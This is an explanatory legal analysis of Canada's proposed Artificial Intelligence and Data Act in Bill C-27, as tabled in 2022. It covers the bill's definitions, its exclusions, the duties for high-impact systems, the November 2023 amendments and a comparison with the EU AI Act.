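# Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as tabled in 2022: duties for high-impact systems and penalties

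## The bill and whom it covered

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence. The government tabled it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, and it lapsed in January 2025 without a final vote. It would have placed duties on businesses that build, supply or run AI systems. Most of those duties applied to "high-impact" systems, a category that later regulations were to define. The duties would have been enforced through ministerial orders, administrative penalties and fines.

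### Three Acts in one bill

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have enacted AIDA and two privacy Acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the private-sector rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's federal privacy law since 2000. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose privacy penalties. AIDA had no predecessor, but the two privacy Acts were a second attempt. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, traces them to Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

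François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled the bill on 16 June 2022. The House of Commons gave it second reading, which is approval in principle, on 24 April 2023, in two recorded votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The official record of the bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), lists 34 meetings of the House industry committee between September 2023 and September 2024. Champagne outlined changes to AIDA in autumn 2023, and *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin by the law firm Fasken, reports that he gave the committee the full text on 28 November. In his covering letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) grouped the changes into five areas: high-impact systems, international alignment, obligations across the AI value chain, general-purpose systems, and the role of a new AI and Data Commissioner.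 The committee never adopted them. The bill was still in committee, and had not reached the Senate, when it died on 6 January 2025 with the prorogation of Parliament, the formal end of a session.

AIDA, in the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), has 41 sections. AIDA's Part 1 (ss. 5 to 37) regulates AI in the private sector, its Part 2 (ss. 38 to 40) creates a few general offences, and s. 41 deals with when the Act takes effect.

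### A law that waits for its regulations

Canadian statutes often set out the outline of a scheme and let the executive set the details by regulation, meaning binding rules that need no new vote in Parliament. In AIDA, every duty in ss. 6 to 12 refers to regulations, usually in the words "in accordance with the regulations". A company reading the Act alone would therefore have learned that it had to address risk, but little about which measures would be enough.

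These rules would have been written by the Governor in Council, formally the Governor General acting on advice but in effect the cabinet, and by the minister in charge of the Act. That minister would have been the Minister of Industry unless the cabinet picked someone else. Under s. 36, the cabinet could make any regulation "for the purposes of this Part", and the subjects listed there were only examples. The minister could make regulations only on the subjects listed in s. 37, which mostly concerned paperwork.

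| Matter left open | Who would have settled it | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria for a high-impact system | Cabinet | 36(b) |
| What justifies unequal treatment by an AI system | Cabinet | 36(a) |
| Measures on anonymized data, risk and monitoring | Cabinet | 36(c) |
| How to assess whether a system is high-impact | Cabinet | 36(d) |
| What counts as "material harm" | Cabinet | 36(e) |
| Auditors' qualifications | Cabinet | 36(f) |
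| The scheme of administrative penalties | Cabinet | 29(4) |
| Further exclusions for public agencies | Cabinet | 3(3) |
| Date or dates of coming into force | Cabinet, by order | 41 |
| Which records to keep | Minister | 37(a) |
| Timing, manner and content of public descriptions | Minister | 37(b) |
| Form of notice after material harm | Minister | 37(c) |

The argument for building a law this way is that a cabinet can revise technical criteria faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The preamble to C-27 makes roughly that argument when it calls for "an agile regulatory framework" that would help organizations comply and innovate. The drawback was that members of Parliament had to vote on the scheme without knowing which systems it would reach. The government's own lawyers had the same problem. In the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the statement on the Charter of Rights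 and Freedoms that accompanies each government bill, they could assess the powers that AIDA conferred, but for the content of the requirements and the penalty scheme they could only note that future regulations would have to meet Charter standards.

The offences in Part 2 of AIDA needed no regulations, but they still depended on s. 41, which would have let the cabinet bring provisions into force on different days or leave some out of force indefinitely.

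### What counted as AI, and who answered for it

Under s. 2, an AI system is a technology that takes data about human activities and, working "autonomously or partly autonomously", uses it to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition names genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then adds "or another technique", so the list excludes very little. A hand-written scoring program could qualify if it worked with some autonomy.

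The phrase about human activities narrows the bill's scope more. A model that forecasts a borrower's defaults plainly processes data related to human activities. One that processes only seismic signals probably doesn't, even if people act on its predictions and get hurt when it is wrong. The merged text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that the November 2023 amendments would have dropped both the list of techniques and the reference to human activities, and would have based the definition on a system's use of a model to make inferences.

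Section 5 then identifies the people with duties, and it uses two overlapping ideas to do so. A "regulated activity" is either of these, when someone does it in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce:

- processing data about human activities, or making such data available, for the purpose of designing, developing or using an AI system;
- designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use, or managing its operations.

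Under the bill, a "person responsible" for an AI system was anyone who designed it, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. A broker who sold consumer records to an AI developer would have been carrying out a regulated activity, and so could have had duties about anonymized data and record-keeping, but would not have been responsible for the system the developer built.

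"Person" is also broad, covering trusts, partnerships, joint ventures and unincorporated associations. The separate fines for individuals in s. 30 confirm that it could include a sole proprietor. Simply using an AI product, as a shopper does when asking a chatbot for advice, would not have made anyone responsible for it, because the user does not manage its operation. An employer who configures a screening tool and runs it on job applicants very likely does, and then shares responsibility with the company that designed the tool and the vendor that supplied it. The 2022 text made all of them "responsible" without dividing most of the duties among them, a problem the minister later tried to fix by promising to clarify obligations across the value chain.

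### Harm and biased output

Part 1 of AIDA aimed to address two kinds of bad result. One was harm, which s. 5 defined as injury to an individual's body or mind, damage to their property, or economic loss to them. For example, if an app that recommends insulin doses from a user's meals and glucose readings recommends too much and the user collapses, that is physical harm.

Every branch of that definition refers to an individual, which excludes many kinds of harm. AIDA's penalty provisions distinguish an individual from "a person who is not an individual", so a company's losses would not have counted. Damage to an election or a river would have counted only to the extent that a particular person suffered injury or loss from it. The Act also refers to graver kinds of harm. Charland and colleagues point out that it never defines "serious harm", and that "material harm", which would have triggered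 a duty to notify the minister, was to be defined by regulation.

The bill defines biased output as content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification" against an individual on one or more grounds prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability, or on a combination of them. Suppose a hiring system marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and so ranks women returning from maternity leave below equally qualified men. The definition covers this indirect differentiation, even though no one programmed the system to consider sex, unless the employer has a justification. The cabinet would decide what counts as a justification.

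Output can be biased without proof of a loss. The hiring system's ranking is biased output as soon as the system produces it, even if a recruiter notices and corrects it. A system that disadvantages people on a ground outside the human rights list, such as low income, does not produce biased output in this sense unless the pattern also tracks a listed ground. The definition also exempts output whose "purpose and effect" are to prevent or reduce disadvantages connected with the prohibited grounds. A tool meant to steer more disabled candidates towards interviews would be exempt if it worked, but its purpose alone would not be enough.

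### The limits of federal power

AIDA refers repeatedly to international and interprovincial trade because of Canada's division of powers. The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the federal Parliament authority to regulate trade and commerce, and the provinces authority over property and civil rights, which covers most contracts and local business. A federal law that set rules for every AI system, including those used in local shops and clinics, would have invited a constitutional challenge. Section 4 therefore states that AIDA's first purpose is to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems through common requirements across the country.

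A Toronto company that sells hiring software to employers in Alberta is clearly in interprovincial trade, and an American company selling to the same employers is in international trade. A group of Winnipeg clinics that writes its own triage tool and uses it only on its own patients looks like a local matter. A Halifax firm is harder to classify if it screens tenants only for Nova Scotia landlords but trains its model on records bought from an Ontario broker and rents computing power in Virginia. The broker's sale crosses a provincial border, but it is unclear whether the firm designs or supplies its system "in the course of" interprovincial trade, and the Act gave no test. Until regulators and courts worked one out, a firm that served only its home province could have argued that AIDA Part 1 did not apply to it.

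The drafters had a broader model in the same bill's privacy Act, which covered personal information that organizations handled in the course of commercial activities generally. That Act also allowed exemptions within provinces whose own privacy law was substantially similar. AIDA was limited to international and interprovincial trade and had no mechanism for accommodating provincial law. The November 2023 amendments would have restated that limit in a new s. 5.1, applying it to systems made available or used in such trade. Like the original bill, they included no test for deciding when local activity was covered.

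Unlike AIDA Part 1, the offences in Part 2, which concern unlawfully obtained personal information and the release of systems that cause serious harm, apply to "every person" and have no trade limit. That scope fits Parliament's separate power over criminal law and the second purpose in s. 4, which is to prohibit certain harmful conduct. Charland and colleagues describe the whole Act as limited to the private sector and to cross-border trade, which is right for Part 1 but too narrow for these offences. The Winnipeg clinics might have had no duty to assess their triage tool but could still have faced prosecution if they recklessly put a dangerous one into use.

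### Government and security exclusions

Section 3 creates two exemptions from the whole Act, including its offences. Under s. 3(1), AIDA does not apply to a "government institution" as defined in the federal Privacy Act, which covers federal departments and ministries, a list of other federal bodies, and Crown corporations and their wholly owned subsidiaries. Section 3(2) exempts any product, service or activity directed or controlled by the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The cabinet could add the heads of other federal or provincial departments and agencies by regulation.

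The first exclusion applies to institutions. If a private company had sold a claims-sorting system to a federal benefits department, the department would have had no duties under AIDA, but s. 3(1) would not have released the company. The second exclusion applies to the product itself, whoever makes it, so a contractor building a surveillance tool under the direction of the signals agency would have had no duties under AIDA for that tool.

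A brief of 21 February 2024, *Re: Bill C-27* (2024), objected to the first exclusion on due process grounds, questioning how someone who challenges a federal institution's decision in the Federal Court could obtain procedural fairness when the Act's oversight did not extend to that institution. The objection is persuasive, because such an applicant would want the kind of records and public descriptions that AIDA required of private operators. Still, AIDA gave individuals no complaint procedure against anyone, so extending it to departments would have helped them only indirectly. The second exclusion seems harder to defend as drafted. It covered any product under the named officials' control, however routine, and the cabinet could have added to the list without returning to Parliament.

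The government's November 2023 amendments left the exclusions in s. 3 unchanged, and the heading of AIDA Part 1 had confined that part to the private sector from the start. Other rules bind federal bodies. The Department of Justice Canada, defending the privacy half of the bill, pointed to the Privacy Act and other legal regimes as safeguards on institutions that collect personal information. Departments also work under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, which requires an impact assessment before they automate certain decisions. These rules partly answer the objection for ordinary departments, but the directive is an internal policy, not a statute, and privacy law does not address an AI system that uses data lawfully but harms people in other ways.

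### The law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the government has tabled no successor to AIDA. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, and DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) says it signals targeted legislation on AI risks. On 15 June, Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, a new private-sector privacy law that the Government of Canada (2026) called a key element in advancing the strategy. The bill has provisions on automated decision-making, but lawyers at Gowling WLG note that it contains no standalone AI statute. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) recorded no second-reading debate before the summer break, and *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported that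 in mid-September the bill's passage still depended on the fall session. Even if it passes, Canada will have no general duties for high-impact AI systems of the kind AIDA proposed.

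## How a system would have become high-impact

Most of a business's duties under AIDA depended on whether its system was high-impact. Section 5(1) defines a high-impact system as an AI system that meets "the criteria for a high-impact system", and leaves those criteria to regulations. The government never published any such regulations.

### The definition and the assessment

The cabinet would not have had to set the criteria, because s. 36 provided only that it "may" make regulations. The section set no deadline, required no consultation and listed no factors for the cabinet to consider.

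Section 7 then required anyone responsible for an AI system to assess, "in accordance with the regulations", whether it was high-impact. This duty covered every AI system within AIDA Part 1, so a company selling a playlist recommender across provincial borders would have had to assess it, just like a company selling triage software. Failing to make an assessment was an offence. The designer, vendor and operator of a single system would each have had to assess it, and the 2022 text included no way for them to ask for a ruling if they disagreed.

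Suppose a Toronto company builds a credit-scoring tool that predicts defaults from applicants' incomes and repayment histories, and licenses it to lenders in several provinces. One lender sets its own cut-off score and runs the tool on its applicants. The company is responsible for the tool, and the lender probably is too. Section 7 would require each responsible party to assess whether the tool is a high-impact system, but the bill as tabled contains no criteria for making that assessment.

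The company and the lender could not have determined from the Act whether the tool was high-impact. The tool could cause harm, since a wrongly refused applicant may lose money and a model that relies on postal codes may give lower scores to people from one ethnic group. But AIDA did not use its definitions of harm and biased output to define a high-impact system. Section 8 dealt with risks from systems already classed as high-impact, and no provision made a risk of harm sufficient for that classification. The Act also did not specify whether a store card with a $500 limit mattered as much as a mortgage, or whether it made a difference that a loan officer took the final decision.

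Read literally, the definition covered no systems until the cabinet set the criteria by regulation. The government planned to write the regulations before bringing the Act into force, so businesses were unlikely to face penalties for misjudging whether a system was high-impact while the criteria were missing. Their absence was a bigger problem for businesses trying to plan ahead and for the members of Parliament who had to vote on the bill.

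### The companion document

On 13 March 2023, nine months after the bill was tabled, the minister's department published a companion document explaining how it meant to apply AIDA. *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, as archived in AGORA, lists seven considerations as "among the key factors" for deciding which systems would be high-impact. The right-hand column below applies them to the credit-scoring tool.

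| Factor | Bearing on the credit-scoring tool |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence of risk to health and safety or to human rights, from intended or unintended effects | Favours the label if the tool may disadvantage a protected group |
| Severity of the potential harm | Depends on the loan |
| Scale of use | Favours the label if many lenders use the tool |
| Harms that have already happened | Depends on the record of similar tools |
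| Whether people can reasonably opt out | Favours the label if most lenders require a score |
| Economic or social imbalance, or the age of the people affected | Favours the label for applicants with few other sources of credit |
| Whether another law adequately regulates the risk | May count against the label |

The last factor is hard to apply to a lender because the document named the Bank Act and human rights laws among the rules that already applied to AI, and noted that the federal banking supervisor was updating its guidelines on model risk. The document gave the factors no weights and set no threshold, so it was unclear whether a tool with five factors in favour of the high-impact label and one against would receive it.

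The document was more helpful about the kinds of system the government had in mind. It described four areas of interest:

- screening systems that affect access to services or employment;
- biometric systems that identify people or infer their characteristics, psychology or behaviour;
- systems that can influence human behaviour at scale, such as online content recommenders;
- systems critical to health and safety, such as autonomous driving and medical triage.

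The first area lists credit as an example, so after March 2023 the Toronto company could reasonably guess that the government wanted to cover its tool. It still could not do the s. 7 assessment, which required legal criteria.

The regulations setting those criteria were due to come into force about 24 months after Royal Assent, the final step in making a bill law. The timetable allowed six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the draft and three for the first regulations to come into force. The document said the Act would take effect in 2025 at the earliest. The four areas were provisional, because the first consultation was to cover which types of system should count as high-impact.

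The document was not binding. AIDA did not refer to it, and s. 36 did not require the cabinet to use its factors or follow its timetable. A later government could have left credit scoring out of the high-impact category without amending the Act.

### The dispute over leaving it to regulations

Elizabeth May, the leader of the Green Party, had raised the problem in the House of Commons on 7 March 2023, six days before the document came out. In her speech, which openparliament.ca reproduces, she quoted the definition as an example of the bill's "tautology" and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" The definition referred to a separate set of rules that could have had real content, so it was not strictly a tautology. But there were no rules yet, so members still could not tell from the definition what the bill covered.

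Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, objected in *AIDA Companion Document* (2023) that the government was asking Parliament to rely on a vague companion document with no legal force. He asked whether anyone would accept a new Income Tax Act that left who pays tax, and on what income, to regulations, even if an "Income Tax Companion Document" came with it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Canada's constitution gives elected legislatures a special role in imposing taxes but not in regulating products. Sookman also wrote that the minister would choose which systems to regulate, but s. 36(b) gave that choice to the cabinet. He was still right on his main point that deciding which systems a law covers is a major policy decision, and the 2022 text left all of it to the executive.

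Business and civil society made much the same complaint for different reasons. Startup and corporate executives told reporters that the uncertainty could stifle innovation, according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) of the University of Ottawa's public-interest technology law clinic worried more about people's rights. They wanted the definition and the factors in the Act itself, and pointed out that a small business would otherwise have to consult three separate documents to classify one system. They proposed covering systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". A court or cabinet could work with that wording, but even in the statute it would not have told the Toronto company much more than the label "high-impact" already did.

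The government argued in the companion document that regulations would allow it to identify high-impact systems precisely, stay compatible with frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, and update the criteria as technology advanced.

The need for updates was a strong reason to let the cabinet define high-impact systems by regulation. The government tabled the bill five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a fixed list from June 2022 could easily have missed general-purpose chatbots. But Parliament could have put a starting list in the Act and let the cabinet revise it, which would have kept the flexibility while letting members know what they were voting for. Even with the definition delegated, the government wanted to amend the bill by autumn 2023 to add sections on general-purpose systems.

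The case for precision was weaker. Regulations can include detailed thresholds that would clutter a statute, but nothing in s. 36 required the cabinet to be precise. International alignment gave some reason to wait, since the EU's law was still a draft in 2022. But that draft already listed high-risk uses in an annex, and Liauw and Krishnamurthy argued that a definition in AIDA would have made the two laws more compatible.

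In *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, disputed the claim that AIDA was "agile" regulation. She argued that agility comes from a regulator that experiments, measures results and adapts, for instance by letting firms test products under supervision. AIDA created no independent regulator and, in her view, merely moved rule-making from Parliament to the executive. She recommended scrapping the bill and holding a proper consultation, since the government had not consulted the public before tabling it.

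Scassa also warned that the government might never make the regulations. Her example was Canada's anti-spam law of 2010, which gave individuals a right to sue that was still not in effect more than a decade later. She attributed the delay to undrafted regulations, but the cabinet had set a start date in July 2017 and cancelled it weeks beforehand. The example therefore fits s. 41 of AIDA, on coming into force, better than s. 36, on regulations. It still supports her broader worry, because under either section the executive could have left Parliament's scheme unfinished.

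### The schedule of November 2023

The government largely conceded the point about clarity. In his letter to the committee, Champagne wrote that a request for more of it had been the most consistent feedback on the bill. The draft amendments from ISED (2023), his department, would have replaced the reference to regulations with a schedule, a list attached to the Act. A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" a listed class. There were seven classes:

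1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and termination;
2. decisions on whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. processing biometric information to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating content on online platforms or deciding how prominently to present it;
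5. health care and emergency services, excluding medical devices for humans;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals who are parties to a case;
7. helping police and other peace officers carry out their law enforcement duties.

The schedule would have made clear that the Toronto company's tool was in the second class, because a loan is a service and the tool helps decide who gets one and at what interest rate. It also showed how little the companion document had settled. The schedule added courts and policing, but none of its seven classes covered autonomous driving, one of the document's examples.

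The cabinet could have added, varied or deleted classes by regulation, but a new s. 36.1 would have required it to first consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, the economy or society; the severity and extent of those impacts; the social and economic circumstances of the people affected; and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. This would have made it a legal duty to consider much of the companion document's list. It would also have extended the assessment to the economy and society, since the 2022 definition of harm covered only losses to individuals. People's ability to opt out would no longer have been a separate factor.

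The merged text by Austin and colleagues shows that the amendments also removed the original s. 7, which required an assessment of every AI system. Instead, the AI and Data Commissioner could have ordered a business to hand over its own assessment, and would then have had to state in writing, with reasons, whether he or she agreed. This would have been a way to settle doubtful cases, although a business could not have demanded a ruling.

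May's question would have had an answer before the final vote. But the cabinet could have deleted a class the next year without returning to Parliament, and regulations would still have set the details of most duties. Scassa told The Logic that the changes left the Act's "overall structure and approach" in place.

The list also drew a new objection, that it was too broad. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, called the classes vague and noted that a system could fall within one without posing any risk of harm. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer, explained in committee testimony (openparliament.ca) that the schedule described "a system used in a high-impact context", which is different from a high-impact system. Another witness observed that health care includes everything from scheduling applications to diagnosis (openparliament.ca). Much diagnostic software counts as a medical device, which Health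 Canada already regulates, so the fifth class would have excluded that software but could have included appointment schedulers.

ISED had already written in the guide accompanying the amendments that obligations were meant to scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal mitigation. The scheduler would still have been labelled high-impact, but its operator would have had a lighter burden, with the size of the reduction again depending on regulations.

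### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lists high-risk uses, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness, in its Annex III. A separate rule covers AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission can amend Annex III under conditions set by the Act, but the European Parliament or the Council can block a change. Canada's Parliament would have had no such veto over changes to AIDA's proposed schedule.

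The EU also dealt with the scheduler problem more directly. A use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk label if the system poses no significant risk. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the qualifying cases, which include narrow procedural tasks and work that only prepares for a human assessment. However, a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so a credit-scoring tool that does this cannot use these exceptions.

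The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, but its duties for high-risk systems were still delayed. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company developing a credit-scoring tool in Frankfurt today can tell from the list that the tool will be high-risk, a year before the duties apply.

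## What those responsible would have had to do

Sections 6 to 12 of AIDA set out the duties. Sections 6, on anonymized data, and 10, on records, applied to regulated activities in general, whether or not the system was high-impact. Section 7 required an assessment of whether a system was high-impact, and the other four sections applied only to systems that were.

Suppose a Calgary company trains a résumé-screening system on past job applications and sells it to an Ontario furniture retailer with stores in several provinces. The retailer runs the system on its own applicants and interviews those who score above a cut-off it sets. The table assumes that the regulations make résumé screening high-impact and that the retailer operates the system in the course of interprovincial trade.

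| Duty | Who had it | What the Act required | What it left to regulations | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymized data (s. 6) | Anyone who handles such data in a regulated activity | Measures on anonymizing, using and managing the data | Content of the measures | Vendor; retailer only if it handles such data |
| Risk (s. 8) | Anyone responsible for a high-impact system | Measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | Content of the measures | Both |
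| Monitoring (s. 9) | Anyone responsible for a high-impact system | Measures to monitor compliance with the s. 8 measures and their effectiveness | Content of the measures | Both |
| Records (s. 10) | Anyone who carries out a regulated activity | A general account of measures taken and of the reasons for the s. 7 assessment | Any further records | Both |
| Description of intended use (s. 11(1)) | Anyone who makes a high-impact system available | A plain-language web page | Timing, manner, extra content | Vendor |
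| Description of actual use (s. 11(2)) | Anyone who manages a high-impact system's operation | A plain-language web page | Timing, manner, extra content | Retailer |
| Notice of harm (s. 12) | Anyone responsible for a high-impact system | Notice to the minister "as soon as feasible" | Meaning of "material harm", form of notice | Both |

### Anonymized data and records

If the vendor removes names and addresses from the résumés before training on them, s. 6 requires it to establish measures for how it anonymizes the data and how it uses or manages the data afterward. The retailer has the same duty only if it handles anonymized data itself, for instance by sending the vendor anonymized hiring records for retraining.

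Section 6 did not require anyone to anonymize data, and AIDA did not define "anonymize". BLG's *Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a law-firm bulletin of June 2022, inferred that the term would have the same meaning as in the privacy Act proposed in the same bill. That Act would not have covered personal information once an organization had anonymized it, so AIDA would have regulated data that the privacy Act did not.

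BLG explained that attackers can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. In a model inversion attack, they reconstruct training data from the model, and in a membership inference attack, they work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. BLG thought s. 6 could require measures against both, in which case the vendor would have had to protect its finished model as well as the résumés.

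Sookman (2023) asked whether new restrictions on anonymized data would impede innovation. Section 6 itself did not prohibit any particular use, so the answer depended on the regulations. The November 2023 amendments would have replaced the section with a requirement for measures on the data, anonymized or not, used to develop general-purpose systems and models for high-impact systems.

Section 10 would have required companies to keep records describing their measures and reasons only "in general terms". A page or two might have been enough unless regulations required more. Companies that had decided their systems were not high-impact would also have had to record their reasons, and the minister could have ordered them to hand those records over. The amendments would have gone further by requiring records that demonstrated a business had met its requirements.

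### Measures against risk

Under s. 8, both the vendor and the retailer would have had to establish measures to "identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output" from the system's use. Say the system marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which puts women returning from maternity leave at a disadvantage. The vendor could compare scores for men and women and stop the system from using those gaps. The retailer could have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected résumés. Section 9 would have required each to establish ways of checking whether staff followed these measures and whether the measures worked.

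The Act did not require any of those particular steps. It did not mention testing or human oversight, and it did not specify how far a business had to reduce the risk. Section 8 did not require a business to have its measures ready before release, so the vendor could have argued that it was free to sell the system first. Sections 8 and 9 required people to establish measures and monitor them, but did not expressly require them to repair a measure that monitoring showed to be failing. A court might well have read that requirement into the duty to mitigate.

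The government meant to fill these gaps by regulation. According to the companion document, AIDA would have required measures to be taken before a high-impact system became available for use. The document's principles for the regulations included human oversight, safety and robustness (stability in varied circumstances). Possible measures ranged from checking a dataset for bias to logging the system's output and intervening when necessary. Small firms could have had simpler governance procedures than large ones.

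### Two public descriptions

Section 11 set out the most specific duty. A vendor supplying a high-impact system would have had to publish how it "is intended to be used" and what kinds of content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it was meant to produce. A retailer operating the system would have had to publish how it used the system and what the system actually produced. Both descriptions would have had to explain the mitigation measures established under section 8.

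The vendor might describe a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter to review, while the retailer's page would have to disclose that it rejects everyone below the cut-off without anyone reading their résumés. BLG suggested that publishing both descriptions could discourage licensees from misusing a system, because anyone could compare its intended use with its actual use.

That would have worked only if someone found both pages. The Act would have required publication on "a publicly available website", but no central register and no link in the job advertisement. The retailer would not have had to name its supplier. Neither company would have had to publish error rates, test results or the risks its measures addressed, unless regulations added them. A rejected applicant could have learned that the retailer used a screening system, but probably not whether it worked well.

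Some companies would have had to write both the supplier's and the operator's descriptions. Under the companion document, managing a system's operations included monitoring it in use, controlling access to its output and changing its operating parameters. A vendor that hosted a résumé-screening system on its own servers and adjusted it for each customer could therefore have been both a supplier and an operator.

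The November 2023 amendments would still have required the operator of a high-impact system to publish a description of it, but not the supplier. In the merged text by Austin and colleagues, the supplier instead prepares a manual and gives it to whoever manages the system. The manual would have been more useful to the retailer than a web page, but the public would have lost the supplier's statement of intended use unless a regulation restored it.

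### Notice of material harm

Section 12 required anyone responsible for a high-impact system to notify the minister if its use "results or is likely to result in material harm". The vendor and the retailer each had this duty, and the Act did not provide for one notice to count for both. BLG thought the section mainly targeted people who discover an unintended effect, since those who deploy a harmful system on purpose are unlikely to report themselves.

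The duty to notify the minister under s. 12 covered only harm, whereas s. 8 also covered the risk of biased output. Suppose the retailer discovered that for six months the screener had ranked women returning from maternity leave too low. It would have had to notify the minister only if the lost interviews had caused, or were likely to cause, material economic loss or psychological harm. The likely loss from one missed interview is hard to estimate, so the retailer could easily have decided that it had nothing to report.

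It also did not have to tell the women, because AIDA did not require anyone to notify people whom an AI system had harmed. The privacy Act in the same bill was stricter about security breaches. According to the Library of Parliament summary, it required organizations to inform individuals if a breach created a real risk of significant harm to them, which could include humiliation or financial loss.

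### Dividing the duties between vendor and operator

Sections 8, 9 and 12 used the same wording for everyone responsible for a high-impact system. BLG thought this would probably keep designers and developers involved after they sold a system, perhaps by monitoring or auditing how customers used it. Developers objected, and ISED reported that they feared obligations "beyond their operational scope or capabilities".

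The example supports them. The vendor may have no way of knowing that the retailer has raised its cut-off or stopped reading rejected résumés. The retailer can't inspect the training data, and each might assume that the other has dealt with bias. One advantage of shared duties is that neither company could have escaped s. 8 by blaming the other. But the 2022 text did not explain how much each had to do.

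According to the companion document, regulations would match each business's monitoring duties to its influence over the risk. In its example, Firm A develops a high-impact system and puts it on the market, and Firm B operates it. Firm A has to test the system and provide documentation. Firm B has to check that its use is appropriate given the limitations Firm A has documented, monitor the system and publish a description of it. If the system causes harm, Firm B is liable only if it failed in its duties as operator. This division was reasonable, but the bill itself did not make it.

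The November 2023 amendments would have put a division into the Act, replacing the "person responsible" with separate duties for each role. Applied to the example, the text set out by Austin and colleagues gives this result:

| Matter | Vendor, before first making the system available | Retailer, while running it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Assess adverse impacts of intended and foreseeable uses; establish mitigation measures | Establish its own measures against harm and biased output |
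| Testing | Test the mitigation measures; ensure reliable performance, even in unusual circumstances | Test its own measures |
| Human oversight | Build in the features that regulations require | Ensure that people oversee the system |
| Information | Prepare an operating manual | Publish a description; let users give feedback |
| Serious harm | No reporting duty | Investigate suspected harm; if confirmed, stop the system and report |

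The amendments added testing, human oversight and a pre-release deadline to the 2022 text. Both companies would also have needed a written accountability framework, covering staff roles, training and risk policies and suited to the size of the business and the risks of the system.

If the retailer had reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor had skipped one of its steps, the retailer would have had to ensure that the step was done. ISED explained that this would maintain minimum standards even where AIDA had not applied earlier in the supply chain. The rule makes sense for a system bought from a supplier outside the Act's reach, but a furniture retailer would struggle to establish whether a model was robust. A substantial change to the system, such as one that made the mitigation measures less effective, would have legally created a separate system. The pre-release duties would then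 have applied again, and ISED intended them to fall on whoever controlled the change.

Under the amendments, the retailer would have had to shut the system down until it had measures in place to mitigate the risk, which s. 12 never required. ISED's guide also covered near misses, where luck or outside intervention prevented serious harm. But the amendments would have raised the threshold from material to serious harm, for which the guide gave death and bodily harm as examples. A résumé screener could have disadvantaged thousands of women without reaching that threshold. A vendor that discovered a dangerous flaw would also no longer have had a statutory duty to report it.

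### Models and open source

Many AI products are built on models that others have published for free. In June 2022, BLG advised open-source developers who offered models for high-impact systems to assume that they had to publish the description required by s. 11. It noted that these developers typically take no responsibility for what others do with their software.

The companion document, published nine months later, gave a narrower interpretation. A model alone was not a complete AI system, so publishing one as open-source software would not have triggered the obligations for "making available for use". Releasing a fully functioning high-impact system would have triggered them, even if its developer gave it away. If the Calgary vendor had built its screener on a model published by a university researcher, only the vendor would have had these obligations.

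This distinction made sense for someone who publishes a component without knowing how it will be used. It was harder to apply to a model released with the software needed to run it, which a downloader could immediately use on résumés. The Act itself did not contain the distinction, and it defined an AI system by what it does, without reference to completeness. BLG's reading of s. 6 created further uncertainty. If a trained model can itself count as anonymized data, a business that distributed one commercially might have had duties under that section anyway.

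The amendments would have regulated models directly. A developer would have had to take measures on a model's training data and the risk of biased output before first making the model available in interprovincial or international trade "for incorporation into a high-impact system". It would also have had to prepare a model card, a document that describes the model to those who build on it. The amendments had no exception for open-source models, but a free, general-purpose release might have fallen outside the rule, because it is unclear whether the developer would be acting in trade or offering the model for a high-impact use.

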